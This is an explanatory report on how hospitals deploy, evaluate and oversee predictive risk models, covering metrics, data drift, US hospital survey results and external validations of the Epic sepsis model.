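# How hospitals deploy predictive models and what their set-ups mean for oversight

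## How a hospital predictive model works and what can go wrong

A hospital predictive model is a statistical or machine-learning program that turns patient data into a risk score or a classification. Hospitals use these models to predict, for example, which patients will develop sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), return soon after discharge or miss an appointment. The data come mostly from the electronic health record (EHR), the software where a hospital keeps patient records and clinicians do much of their work. Some hospitals use vendor models, which come from their EHR company or another outside company. Others develop home-built models, and some use both kinds.

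Hospitals commonly use models to predict clinical deterioration, which means that a patient's condition worsens and their risk of complications and death rises. Researchers often measure it as a transfer from an ordinary ward to intensive care, or a death on the ward. In *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024) write that deterioration affects up to 5% of hospital patients, and that delays in escalating their care are common and associated with higher mortality.

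### From the record to the bedside

A hypothetical hospital runs a deterioration model on its general wards. At 2 p.m. a nurse enters the vital signs of a 71-year-old man with pneumonia, who is breathing faster than he was that morning and needs more oxygen. Every 15 minutes a program collects the age and latest vital signs, laboratory results and nursing assessments of every patient on the ward.

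Before a model can calculate anything, the hospital's engineers have to decide which recorded values it should use. *An operational guide to translational clinical machine learning in academic medical centers* (Poddar, Marwaha and colleagues, 2024) describes a deterioration model for which the record held around ten blood pressure variables and two separate systems held the patient's location. Missing values need a rule too. The model in *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2025) has 97 inputs and generally reuses a patient's last known value when a new one is missing. It stops reusing blood gas and lactate results after 24 hours, because those values change fast and clinicians tend to order the tests only for patients who are already getting worse.

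The formula then produces a score for the man with pneumonia, say 68 out of 100. The software flags a patient or sends an alert when the score is above a threshold, which the hospital has set at 65, so his nurse and doctor get a message. They meet at the bedside, work through a checklist of likely causes, order a chest X-ray and agree on what to do if he is no better by evening.

This chain is based on a real one at Stanford Hospital, which *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) evaluated. Stanford used the Epic Deterioration Index, a model from the EHR company Epic that computes a score every 15 minutes from 31 items in the record. When the score reached 65, the nurse and physician received an alert to hold a short structured meeting, but the alert did not require any particular treatment.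 To test whether this helped, the researchers compared patients whose highest score was just above 65 with those whose highest score was just below it, assuming that the two groups differed in little except the alert. Emergency team calls, intensive care transfers and cardiac arrests were 10.4 percentage points less frequent in the group just above 65 (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1). There was no clear difference in deaths.

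The same comparison on data from before the rollout showed no significant difference, which supports a causal interpretation. But the estimate is fragile, because the interval around it included zero when the researchers added patients more than nine points from the threshold. The estimate is also for the combined effect of the score, the alert and the meeting, so a hospital that installed the score but skipped the meeting could not count on the same benefit.

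### Counting right and wrong alerts

Suppose a hospital admits 10,000 patients in a year and 500 of them deteriorate. The model flags 1,000 patients, including 250 of the 500 who deteriorate.

| | Deteriorated | Did not deteriorate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 250 | 750 | 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 250 | 8,750 | 9,000 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients who deteriorate whom the model flagged, here 250 ÷ 500, or 50%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who deteriorate, here 250 ÷ 1,000, or 25%. So the model misses half of the deteriorations, and three in four alerts are false. The alerts are still much better than chance, since a flagged patient is five times as likely to deteriorate as the average patient. Nurses see every day how often alerts are correct, but they can't directly observe the sensitivity because nothing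 marks the 250 patients who deteriorated without an alert.

Edelson and colleagues ran the Epic index retrospectively over 362,926 admissions to seven hospital campuses in the Yale New Haven system. At a threshold of 54, it flagged 10.5% of all admissions and 53.7% of those that ended in deterioration (its sensitivity), for a PPV of about 24%. When they instead counted each score separately, and checked whether it came within 24 hours of a deterioration, the same threshold gave a sensitivity of 24.2% and a PPV of 14.5%. Two accurate reports on the same model can therefore give sensitivities that differ by a factor of two. Neither set of figures shows how early the warnings came. The median was one hour, with missed deteriorations counted as no warning.

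Raising the alert threshold reduces false alarms but misses more cases. When Churpek and colleagues raised theirs from 93 to 97, PPV rose from 9.0% to 14.2% and sensitivity fell from 51.8% to 38.6%. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, argue that choosing a threshold is a medical decision, because it depends on how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm. Where the score is a probability, a doctor who acts at a predicted risk of 10% accepts up to nine false alarms for each true one. For a model that guides ovarian surgery, clinicians from different countries gave defensible thresholds ranging from 5% to 40%. Stanford chose its threshold of 65 on more statistical grounds, because that score gave the best combination of sensitivity and PPV, at 20% each.

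### Ranking patients and getting the risk right

Sensitivity and PPV describe a model at one threshold, while the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes its performance across all thresholds. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who has the event scores higher than a randomly chosen patient who does not. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 means perfect ranking. In the invented hospital, 500 patients deteriorated and 9,500 did not, which gives 4.75 million possible pairs of one patient from each group. An AUROC of 0.80 would mean that the model gives the higher score to the patient who deteriorated in 3.8 million of those pairs.

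Developers and vendors often quote the AUROC, which depends only on the order in which a model ranks patients by risk. Dividing every predicted risk by 100 would leave it unchanged, even though no patient would then look ill enough to treat. Van Calster and colleagues add that no AUROC value marks the point where a model becomes useful. The AUROC can still be used to compare tools on the same patients. At Yale, the Epic index reached 0.808, and the National Early Warning Score, a simple points system that needs no computer, reached 0.829.

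Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies, which the AUROC does not measure. If a well-calibrated model gives a group of patients a 10% risk, about 10 in 100 of them should have the event. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two British models of ten-year heart disease risk. The well-calibrated model had an AUROC of 0.771, and the other, which overestimated risk, had an AUROC of 0.776. At a treatment threshold of 20%, the first model selected 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and the second selected 206. A hospital that compared only AUROCs would have slightly preferred the model that overestimated risk.

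### The life of a model and the people around it

The developer writes the model. The EHR vendor, which may also be the developer, supplies the software in which most scores appear. Hospital IT staff connect the data and keep the program running. A governance committee, where a hospital has one, approves models and can have them changed or withdrawn. Clinicians receive the scores and decide what to do. Patients supply the data and are affected by those decisions. Regulators decide whether companies may market certain models as medical devices. By the time of the Yale comparison in 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared two general deterioration scores, but not the more widely available Epic index.

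| Stage | What happens | Who mostly acts |
|---|---|---|
| Need | Staff name a decision that a score could improve | Clinicians, managers |
| Building or buying | A team writes a model, or the hospital acquires one | Developer, EHR vendor |
| Local validation | Analysts test the model on the hospital's own data before anyone uses it in care | Hospital analysts, IT staff |
| Going live | The hospital approves the model, connects the alerts and trains the staff | Governance committee, IT staff, clinicians |
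| Monitoring | Analysts repeat the checks while the model is in use | Hospital analysts, vendor |
| Updating | The developer refits the formula, or the hospital moves the threshold | Developer, governance committee |
| Retirement | The hospital switches the model off and tells its users | Governance committee, IT staff |

Real projects return to some stages and skip others. Some hospitals add a silent run before going live, in which the model runs on live data but clinicians don't see its output. Local validation matters because a model's performance varies between sites, even nearby ones. Across the seven Yale campuses, the AUROC of the Epic index ranged from 0.727 to 0.856.

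### Why approving a model once is not enough

A committee approves a model on evidence from past data, which may already differ from the live data. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021) studied a University of Michigan model that predicts *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut infection that patients can catch in hospital. They had tested it on a research database that received cleaned-up records a day to a week late, and then ran it silently for a year on a near-live feed. The AUROC fell from 0.778 to 0.767, and the Brier score, a measure of error in the predicted risks, worsened from 0.163 to 0.189. These losses were small, and the researchers traced them mainly to differences in how the two systems extracted and processed the data, even though the year of live data fell in the COVID-19 pandemic, when patients and hospital routines changed. For instance, staff may enter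 a blood pressure hours after taking it and backdate the entry, so the record later looks more complete than it was at the time.

A feed can also break outright. If a laboratory changes a code, for example, a field may arrive empty, and the program may go on producing scores without that data. Nurses who see no alerts cannot tell whether the alert is broken or no patient has triggered it. *Agile Acceptance Test–Driven Development of Clinical Decision Support Advisories*, a 2018 paper on testing alerts, lists changed data codes among the common causes of defects and warns that missing alerts can escape notice for long periods.

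A model can also lose accuracy more slowly through drift, which is a change over time in patients, practice or data. A hospital may open a cancer ward and admit sicker people. A new drug may spare patients an operation that the model was built to predict. Poddar and colleagues give the example of the diagnosis codes introduced with COVID-19, which worsened the performance of models trained on older records.

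*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four models at a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody altered the models or their thresholds. The AUROC of the deterioration model was 0.82 at validation, 0.81 in the first six months of use and 0.78 after that. Over the same periods, its calibration slope, which should be 1, fell from 1.01 to 0.88 to 0.71. A slope below 1 means that the high predictions are too high and the low ones too low. The predicted risks had become visibly wrong while the ranking of patients still looked fine, so a hospital that tracked only the AUROC would have noticed the problem late. The decline was more closely associated with missing and delayed inputs than with changes in patient demographics. This is only an association, found in four models at one organisation, but it is consistent with the Michigan result.

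A model can also stay accurate but stop affecting care because staff no longer respond to it. Researchers call this alert fatigue, when clinicians respond inadequately because alerts come too often and add too much work. *Clinical Implementation of Predictive Models Embedded within Electronic Health Record Systems* (Lee, Shah and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 44 studies of models in clinical use. Fourteen of them discussed alert fatigue, and 11 of those involved alerts that interrupt a clinician's work. The evidence on wearable monitors, a related technology, is starker. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, covers 48 studies that examined alerts, 30 of which reported mainly negative effects. Some of them describe staff who ignored alarms, including alarms that could have signalled deterioration. A model's AUROC doesn't measure how staff respond,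 so a hospital has to look at what they do after an alert to find these problems.

### What oversight means

Overseeing predictive models means being able to tell which ones are running, see how they perform, change or stop them, and say who must do so.

Suppose the invented hospital's laboratory adopts a new code for lactate, and the deterioration model loses that input. Someone has to know that a model on the wards uses the lactate field, which is hard if the hospital keeps no list of its models. Someone also has to notice that the field is empty or that the number of alerts has dropped. Then someone has to be able to repair the connection, or switch off the alerts in the meantime, and if the model comes from a vendor, the company may control part of that. These abilities can sit with different people in different organisations, and a hospital may have one without the others. For example,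 ward staff may see that the alerts have become useless but have no way to stop them.

Whether anyone uses the other three abilities depends on the fourth. Poddar and colleagues advise project teams to find each model an "operational home", a team responsible for keeping it running for at least the expected length of the project. That minimum looks short, because most of the decline in Kopanitsa's deterioration model came after the first six months, when a team set up for a half-year pilot would already have disbanded.

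## How the surveys were done and what their numbers mean

Evidence on how many hospitals oversee their models comes mainly from two American sources. In 2020, researchers interviewed staff at 20 academic medical centres about how they ran predictive models. The American Hospital Association (AHA) surveys hospitals about information technology every year, and has included questions on predictive models since 2023. The interviews are detailed but cover a small and unusual group of hospitals. More than 2,000 hospitals answer the AHA IT survey, but mostly by ticking boxes, so their answers give less detail.

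### Interviews at 20 academic centres

*A survey of extant organizational and computational setups for deploying predictive models* (Kashyap and colleagues, 2021) examined the arrangements early adopters used. The researchers searched conference submissions and the publications of academic centres with accredited training in clinical informatics for health systems that had publicly described a machine-learning model they were planning, running or testing. They found 34, contacted all of them, and interviewed 21 people at 20 sites between February and May 2020.

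All 20 sites were academic medical centres, and eight were in the top 20 of the *US News* hospital ranking. Fourteen had at least one model in live use, and the other six had models only in development. The interviewers adjusted their questions based on earlier interviews. Three clinicians who work in informatics then sorted the sites into types until all three agreed.

The researchers picked health systems that talk publicly about their models, so the sample was far from random. That suits a search for arrangements that nobody had yet catalogued, but it is a poor way to count them. Eight of the 20 sites, or 40%, had a central AI team or were setting one up. Even if the 20 had been a random sample of hospitals, the 95% confidence interval around that 40% would run from about 22% to 61%. Some percentages in the paper are also out of the 14 sites with live models rather than all 20, so eight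 sites appear as 40% and three sites as 21%.

Kashyap and colleagues acknowledge that other hospitals may build fewer models and rely more on their EHR vendor. Their study also had to rely on each site's description of itself. Seventeen of the 21 interviewees held senior posts, and senior managers may know better how a process should run than how it runs in practice.

### Who fills in the national survey

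The AHA invites the chief executive of every US hospital, member or not, and asks that the person who knows most about the hospital's IT, usually the chief information officer, complete the form. ASTP, the US health department's technology office, funds the survey, and its staff publish many of the results. One of their reports, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), gives response rates of 58% in 2023 (2,547 hospitals) and 51% in 2024 (2,253 hospitals). These are all non-federal acute care hospitals, so the results leave out federal ones, such as those for military veterans, and don't represent hospitals in other countries.

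Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) analysed the same survey in *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* and found that hospitals that didn't respond were more likely than those that did to be small, rural and outside a multi-hospital system. Hospitals like that are also less likely to use models.

The researchers therefore weight the results. They estimate each hospital's probability of responding from characteristics such as its size, ownership and region, then weight each respondent by the inverse of that probability. If hospitals of a certain kind had a one-in-four chance of responding, each one that did respond would count as four. In 2024, 1,587 of the 2,080 hospitals that gave a usable answer (76%) had a predictive model in their EHR. The weighted national estimate is 71%.

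Weighting can correct only for characteristics that the researchers have measured. Two small rural hospitals might have the same ownership and be in the same region, but only one employs an analyst who checks its models and has time for questionnaires. If only that hospital responds, weighting makes it represent both. If this is common, the national rates of evaluation are too high. Nobody knows by how much, but the error could be large when half of the hospitals don't respond. If 71% of responding hospitals had checked most of their models and only 50% of the others had, the true rate would be about 61%.

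Polls by consultancies and market-research firms are weaker still. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) cites a 2023 poll of 100 leading healthcare organisations, which found that 25% already used generative AI. With 100 respondents, the margin of sampling error is more than eight percentage points either way. "Leading" organisations also can't represent American hospitals as a whole, half of which have fewer than 100 beds. Firms often publish such polls without the response rate or the full list of questions.

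### Why the 2023 survey produced two results

The AHA asks hospitals what share of their predictive models "have been evaluated using data from your hospital or health system", once for accuracy and once for bias. The form's examples are sensitivity and specificity for accuracy and, for bias, whether false positives are equally common across groups of patients. Hospitals can answer all, most, some, few, none or don't know.

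Two published summaries of the 2023 answers differ widely. In January 2025, Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues reported in *Health Affairs* that 61% of the hospitals using models had evaluated them for accuracy on their own data, and 44% for bias. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* gives the same figures. In September 2025, Chang and colleagues reported 80% for accuracy and 73% for bias.

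The gap probably comes from what each team counted as evaluating. Chang and colleagues' figures of 80% and 73% include hospitals that had evaluated only a few of their models. When Chang and colleagues counted only hospitals that had evaluated all or most of their models, the shares were 63% and 44%, very close to the *Health Affairs* figures. A difference in samples does not explain the gap, since MedTech Dive reports that the *Health Affairs* study had 1,696 model-using hospitals, the same number as Chang and colleagues had.

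Two other papers support this reading. Everson and Nong, who both worked on the *Health Affairs* study, used the stricter definition in their 2025 paper with Richwine, counting only hospitals that evaluated most or all of their models. They also describe the 2023 result as the share of hospitals that evaluated "consistently". Huang and colleagues, a separate team, calculated that 62.6% of hospitals evaluated all or most of their models for accuracy in 2023, and 45% did so for bias. This reading is still inferred from similar numbers, and it leaves a gap of about two points on accuracy, which may come from how each team handled blank or "don't know" answers. All of these papers use the same survey, so their agreement doesn't confirm that the hospitals answered correctly.

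The stricter share is more useful for oversight, because a hospital that has checked two of its 20 models has left 18 unchecked, and a patient may depend on any of them. The broader share better indicates how many hospitals can evaluate a model at all.

This distinction is easy to lose when retelling the results. McDill (2025), in *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools for accuracy*, wrote for the University of Minnesota that fewer than half of the hospitals using these tools had evaluated them for bias. Almost three-quarters had done so for at least a few models. *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, a 2026 paper on evaluating healthcare AI, wrongly applies the 61% to 2,425 hospitals "using predictive models". That is the number of hospitals that answered the question about use, and only 1,696 of them used any.

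### What hospitals reported in 2024

The AHA repeated the two questions in 2024 and added a third, on "post-implementation evaluation or monitoring", meaning checks after a model goes live. The table gives the results from Chang and colleagues as shares of the hospitals that use predictive models. Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.

| Type of check | All or most models | Some or few models | At least a few models | Don't know |
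|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, 2023 | 63% | 17% | 80% | not given |
| Accuracy, 2024 | 71% | 11% | 82% | 15% |
| Bias, 2023 | 44% | 29% | 73% | not given |
| Bias, 2024 | 57% | 17% | 74% | 21% |
| After going live, 2024 | 58% | 20% | 79% | 18% |

Evaluation rates barely changed between the two years on the broader count, but on the stricter one, evaluation for accuracy rose by eight points and evaluation for bias by 13. This suggests that hospitals already checking some of their models went on to check most of them. Part of the change may come from differences in which hospitals responded each year. Huang and colleagues' sample had 4,055 yearly responses from 2,562 hospitals, so 1,493 hospitals were in it for both years and 1,069 for only one.

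There is no trend yet for checks after going live, because the AHA did not ask about them until 2024. The web version of ASTP's report mislabels the chart's bar for these checks as 2023 data.

Very few hospitals answered that they had checked none of their models. Subtracting those that checked at least a few and those that didn't know leaves only about 3% for accuracy, 5% for bias and 3% for checks after going live. "Don't know" was a much more common answer, but it is hard to interpret because a research group or a clinical department may have tested a model without telling the IT office. Even so, in about one hospital in six, the person who was supposed to know most about its IT could not say whether anyone had checked its models for accuracy.

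How researchers treat "don't know" answers changes the rates a lot. Leaving out the hospitals that gave them would raise the share that evaluated all or most models for accuracy from 71% to 84%, the share for bias from 57% to 72%, and the share for checks after going live from 58% to 71%.

Huang and colleagues found that the share of hospitals that didn't know who had developed their models also rose, from 1.0% in 2023 to 16.8% in 2024. A change in the survey form may explain some of the increase. In 2023, respondents who didn't know whether their hospital used models were instructed to skip the questions that followed, but the 2024 answer options don't include that instruction.

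Everson and colleagues also included hospitals whose models run only outside the EHR, and got somewhat lower rates for 2024. They found that 66% of hospitals had evaluated most or all of their models for accuracy and 53% for bias, and that 53% had checked them after they went live. The 95% confidence interval for accuracy runs from 63% to 68%. Changing the definition has a much larger effect than this margin, moving the 2023 rate for bias by 29 points.

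About 47% of hospitals reported doing all three checks on most or all of their models, 21% reported doing one or two that widely, and 33% reported doing none that widely. If the three checks were unrelated, about 18% of hospitals would report all three and 8% would report none. Hospitals that reported one check therefore tended to report the others, perhaps because they have staff for this work, or because some respondents hurried and ticked the same column for all three.

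The 33% is also easy to misread because it includes hospitals that evaluated only some of their models, even though Everson and colleagues write that almost one-third of hospitals followed none of these practices.

### What a hospital can count as an evaluation

The AHA does not define what counts as an adequate evaluation. Respondents do not report how many patients the evaluation covered, when it took place, what it found or whether anyone acted on it. A hospital that once calculated an AUROC on 200 old records can give the same answer as one that tests every model each month.

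The stricter measure can rank a less careful hospital above a more careful one. Suppose one hospital has two models and has run a quick test of each, while another has 40 and closely monitors the 15 that could do the most harm. The first would answer "all" and count as evaluating its models, but the second would answer "some" and not count.

An answer about the share of models checked also doesn't show which ones they were, so a hospital that answers "most" may still have left out its sepsis model. According to Fierce Healthcare, Nong and colleagues found that hospitals using models to predict inpatient risk were more likely to report local evaluation than hospitals using them for outpatient follow-up or billing. The researchers suggest that hospitals may wrongly see administrative models as less risky.

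The question about checks after launch is the least specific of the three, because it covers both a single test and regular monitoring. The 79% is therefore an upper limit on the share of hospitals that report repeated checks. It also includes hospitals that track only the AUROC, and tracking that alone would have revealed the decline in Kopanitsa's deterioration model late.

All of these rates are also shares of hospitals. The 71% for accuracy is the share of hospitals that check most of their models, and the share of models checked, or of patients in those hospitals, may differ. Hospitals with fewer than 100 beds make up half of the weighted sample that Everson and colleagues used, and those with 400 or more make up 11.5%, although a large hospital treats many more patients.

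### One answer for many hospitals

Of the 2,080 hospitals in Chang's 2024 sample, 1,620 belonged to a multi-hospital system. Where a system runs its IT centrally, one officer may fill in the form for many hospitals, or many may rely on the same information from head office. If an officer responsible for 50 hospitals ticks "most" on every form, the survey will count 50 hospitals as evaluating their models on the basis of one person's judgement.

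Something like this seems to have happened with for-profit hospitals, many of which belong to large chains. Chang and colleagues give evaluation rates by hospital type in a table that doesn't define the rates, though the numbers match the "all or most" shares. In 2024, 83% of for-profit hospitals reported evaluating models for accuracy, 83% for bias and 81% after the models went live. The rates for non-profit hospitals varied more, at 72%, 55% and 56%.

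Among for-profit hospitals that used models, the share with home-built models fell from 83% in 2023 to 43% in 2024. So many hospitals are unlikely to have independently given up their own models within a year. A few chains changing their answers, or not responding in 2024, would explain the drop more easily. Chang and colleagues attribute some of the large changes in where models come from partly to decisions by whole hospital systems.

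If hospitals in the same health system give similar answers, the survey contains less independent information than it would with the same number of unrelated hospitals, and the published confidence intervals are probably too narrow. Huang and colleagues, for example, account for the same hospital responding in both years, but not for similar answers from hospitals in the same system.

The wording of the question makes this worse. It refers to data from "your hospital or health system", so a hospital can count a test that another hospital in its system carried out. Results from one site may not hold at another, as the comparison of the Yale campuses showed.

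### What the 2025 and 2026 questionnaires add

In 2023 and 2024 the American Hospital Association's (AHA's) main question on use covered only models that show their output in the EHR, or in an app embedded in the EHR or opened from it, so it missed programs that calculate a score elsewhere and text it to a nurse. The AHA's *2025 AHA Annual Survey Information Technology Supplement* (2025) has a separate question on models outside the EHR.

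It also has two new questions. The first is about the share of a hospital's models for which it has information on development, testing and use, such as the training data, test results and intended purposes. The second is about the share for which end users can see this information. The answers should provide information that the evaluation rates can't, because a hospital may have tested a vendor's model on its own patients and still not know which patients' data the vendor used to train it.

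The AHA also changed its wording for checks made after a model goes live to "evaluation or monitoring of accuracy, bias or impact". A hospital that tracks whether its alerts lead to faster treatment can now more clearly count that as monitoring. If the share of hospitals reporting these checks rises between 2024 and 2025, the new wording could be part of the reason.

*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports results from the 2025 survey, to which 2,351 hospitals responded, a response rate of 55%. In those results, 69% of hospitals used predictive models of some kind and 57% had them integrated into the EHR. One sentence in the paper gives the first figure as 66%, which is the share using both predictive and generative AI.

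The 57% is not comparable with the 71% for 2024. Richwine and colleagues counted "don't know" as not using a model, while Chang and colleagues left out hospitals that gave that answer. The new form also has a separate place to report models outside the EHR, and its question on integrated models no longer mentions apps that open from the EHR. Some hospitals may therefore have moved their answer from one question to the other without changing any software. The paper reporting the 57% covers adoption and where the models come from, but not evaluation, so the 2024 rates are still the ones to use for evaluation and monitoring.

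For 2026, the American Hospital Association (2026) has kept the question on what information hospitals hold, but dropped the ones on what end users can see and on who developed the models. Hospitals still report, for each use, whether the tool comes from their EHR developer or another source. Hospitals that predict inpatient risk will also be asked whether they have in routine use, not just in a pilot, an algorithm to detect sepsis early or one to flag patients at high risk of falling. Researchers will be able to count the hospitals that routinely use a sepsis model, but they still won't be able to tell how many of those have tested it, because the evaluation question covers all of a hospital's models together.

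## Vendor models and models built in the hospital

In the 2024 AHA IT survey, 80% of the hospitals that used predictive models had at least one from their EHR developer, 52% had one from another company and 50% had one they had built themselves. These shares add up to 182%, so at least 41% of the hospitals had models from more than one source. Anyone who wants to know what a hospital's staff can check therefore has to ask about each model separately.

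Even among hospitals with fewer than 100 beds, 46% reported a home-built model. But only 23% of independent hospitals reported one, compared with 55% of hospitals in multi-hospital systems. In many cases, "self-developed" probably means that a central team built the model and supplied it to the hospital. Ward staff may understand such a model no better than they would a purchased one.

### What hospitals use each kind for

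The published results group hospitals by whether they have at least one model from their EHR developer (80%) or get all their models from elsewhere (20%). The 2023 figures in the table are the 2024 figures minus the published changes.

| Use | Some models from the EHR developer, 2023 → 2024 | Models only from other sources, 2023 → 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting inpatient risk | 96% → 93% | 75% → 87% |
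| Finding high-risk outpatients | 91% → 88% | 31% → 82% |
| Simplifying billing | 43% → 58% | 13% → 73% |
| Scheduling | 48% → 67% | 59% → 65% |
| Recommending treatments | 51% → 53% | 17% → 16% |
| Monitoring health, e.g. with wearables | 39% → 37% | 14% → 17% |

Hospitals answered separate questions about how they used models and who developed them, so the table can't show who developed the model for each use. A hospital with a sepsis model from its EHR developer and a billing model it built itself counts in the left-hand column for both uses.

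A few large chains may account for the jumps of 60 and 51 points in the right-hand column and for the drop in home-built models at for-profit hospitals. That column covers only about 317 hospitals in 2024, roughly a third of them for-profit. (Of the 222 for-profit hospitals in the sample, about 153 used models, and three-quarters of those had none from their EHR developer.) A chain that owns 100 hospitals and buys one billing product could shift a figure in that column by around 30 points.

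### What a hospital can inspect and change

The next table shows the usual arrangements, though contracts vary. The public evidence about Epic's sepsis model is much better than that about most other products.

| | EHR developer's model | Another company's model | Home-built model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | A description, unless the hospital retrains the model | A description at most | Full access |
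| Input variables | Customers can usually see the list | Often visible, since the hospital supplies the data | The hospital chooses them |
| Formula or code | Sometimes readable, rarely editable | Usually secret | Readable and editable |
| Threshold | The hospital sets it, with the vendor's advice | Often the hospital's choice | The hospital sets it |
| Version | The vendor writes it, and the hospital may choose when to switch | The company may control updates | The hospital controls it, if the team keeps records |
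| Log of scores | Usually in the hospital's own record system | Depends on where the model runs | Whatever the team decides to store |

The first Epic sepsis model shows how uneven this access can be. In 2021 a company spokesperson told TechTarget that customers had "complete transparency" into the model, including its formula and inputs. But Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) write in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* that Epic trained it on data from three healthcare organisations that it did not name. An analyst at another hospital could see how the model weighed a laboratory result, but could not check whether the training patients resembled the hospital's own. The University of Michigan's hospital operations committee did choose the alert threshold, setting it at 6 on a scale of 0 to 100, within Epic's suggested range of 5 to 8.

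A hospital has more access to a model it built itself, but only while somebody there understands the code. If the one analyst who wrote it leaves without documenting the training data, the hospital may know less about its own model than about a vendor's.

### The case for buying and the case for building

A vendor can spread the cost of development and support over hundreds of hospitals. A hospital with 2,000 admissions a year, 4% of them with sepsis, sees only 80 sepsis cases, which is very few for training a model with dozens of inputs. Because many hospitals use the same vendor product, researchers can also compare results between sites, and the vendor can act on what they find, as Epic did when it redesigned its sepsis model.

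A fault in a vendor's model can reach every customer at once. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts from the Epic model before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* describes how alerts jumped when the pandemic began, even though the hospitals had cancelled planned operations and had fewer patients. Models built in the hospitals would have scored the same patients, but not all with the same formula.

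An EHR company that sells predictive models also controls the platform they run on, so its own model is the easiest one for a hospital to switch on, whether or not it is the best. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, praised Epic for letting hospitals run their own models inside its software. But in remarks that Healthcare Innovation (2021) reprinted, he argued that a company that both controls the platform and sells models on it should face more scrutiny.

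A hospital that builds its own model can predict the outcome it cares about and use the fields its nurses actually fill in. It can also trace faults more easily. When the Michigan infection model lost accuracy on live data, Ötles and colleagues could trace the loss to differences between two data systems because they had the code and both sets of data. A customer with only a vendor's scores would have seen the decline but could not have explained it.

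A hospital that builds its own models needs a permanent team. The people who test a home-built model are often the people who made it, and their careers and budgets depend on the result. A vendor has the same conflict of interest, but its customers can at least run their own tests.

### The first Epic sepsis model

Epic released its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The first version was a logistic regression, a formula that combines inputs, each with a fixed weight, into a risk score. Epic reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites.

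*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Ötles and colleagues, 2021), the best-known outside test, covered 38,455 hospitalizations of 27,697 adults at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. The AUROC was 0.63. At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalizations (18%). These included only 843 of the 2,552 hospitalizations with sepsis, so the sensitivity was 33% and the PPV was 12%. Staff would have had to assess eight flagged patients to find one who had sepsis or would develop it.

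Some press reports overstated the result. HealthITAnalytics, for instance, wrote that the model correctly identified at-risk patients 63% of the time. That number is the AUROC, and the model flagged only a third of the patients with sepsis.

Most of the debate since has been about why Epic's figures were so much higher. In *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, published by IHPI, a health policy institute at the University of Michigan, Singh attributed the gap to the two teams' different definitions of sepsis. Epic used billing codes, which hospitals and departments assign inconsistently, and counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of the federal agencies that track sepsis. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not the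 one that matters to hospitals or patients.

Epic disputed the study. Its spokesperson said the researchers had ignored the tuning that a hospital should do before going live, and had picked a threshold that flags many patients. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the company thought a low threshold would suit a rapid response team and a higher one would suit ward doctors and nurses.

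A higher threshold would not have fixed the model's poor performance. It would have reduced the false alarms, but the model would have missed even more than the 67% of cases it already missed. The threshold of 6 was also within the range that Epic suggested, and the AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold.

The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, a figure both sides also cited. Epic presented them as people whom doctors might otherwise have missed, and the researchers presented them as only 7% of all sepsis patients. Staff would have had to respond to about 38 flagged hospitalizations for each of these patients. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how long each assessment takes and how often earlier antibiotics would have changed the outcome, which the study did not measure.

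### Results at other hospitals

Michigan is a referral centre with very sick patients, so the model might have done better elsewhere. Lyons and colleagues looked into this in 2023 with more than 800,000 encounters from nine hospitals. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients, and that such models may be most useful in hospitals with less severe cases.

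*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combines those nine hospitals with two other studies and gives a pooled AUROC of 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70). The heterogeneity index is 99.7%, which means that nearly all the variation between results came from real differences between sites or methods rather than chance. Neither the pooled AUROC nor Epic's figures are therefore a reliable guide to how a model will perform at a particular hospital.

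*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) reports a sensitivity of 14.7% and a positive predictive value of 7.6% for sepsis within six hours in two county emergency departments in Houston. The median warning time was zero minutes.

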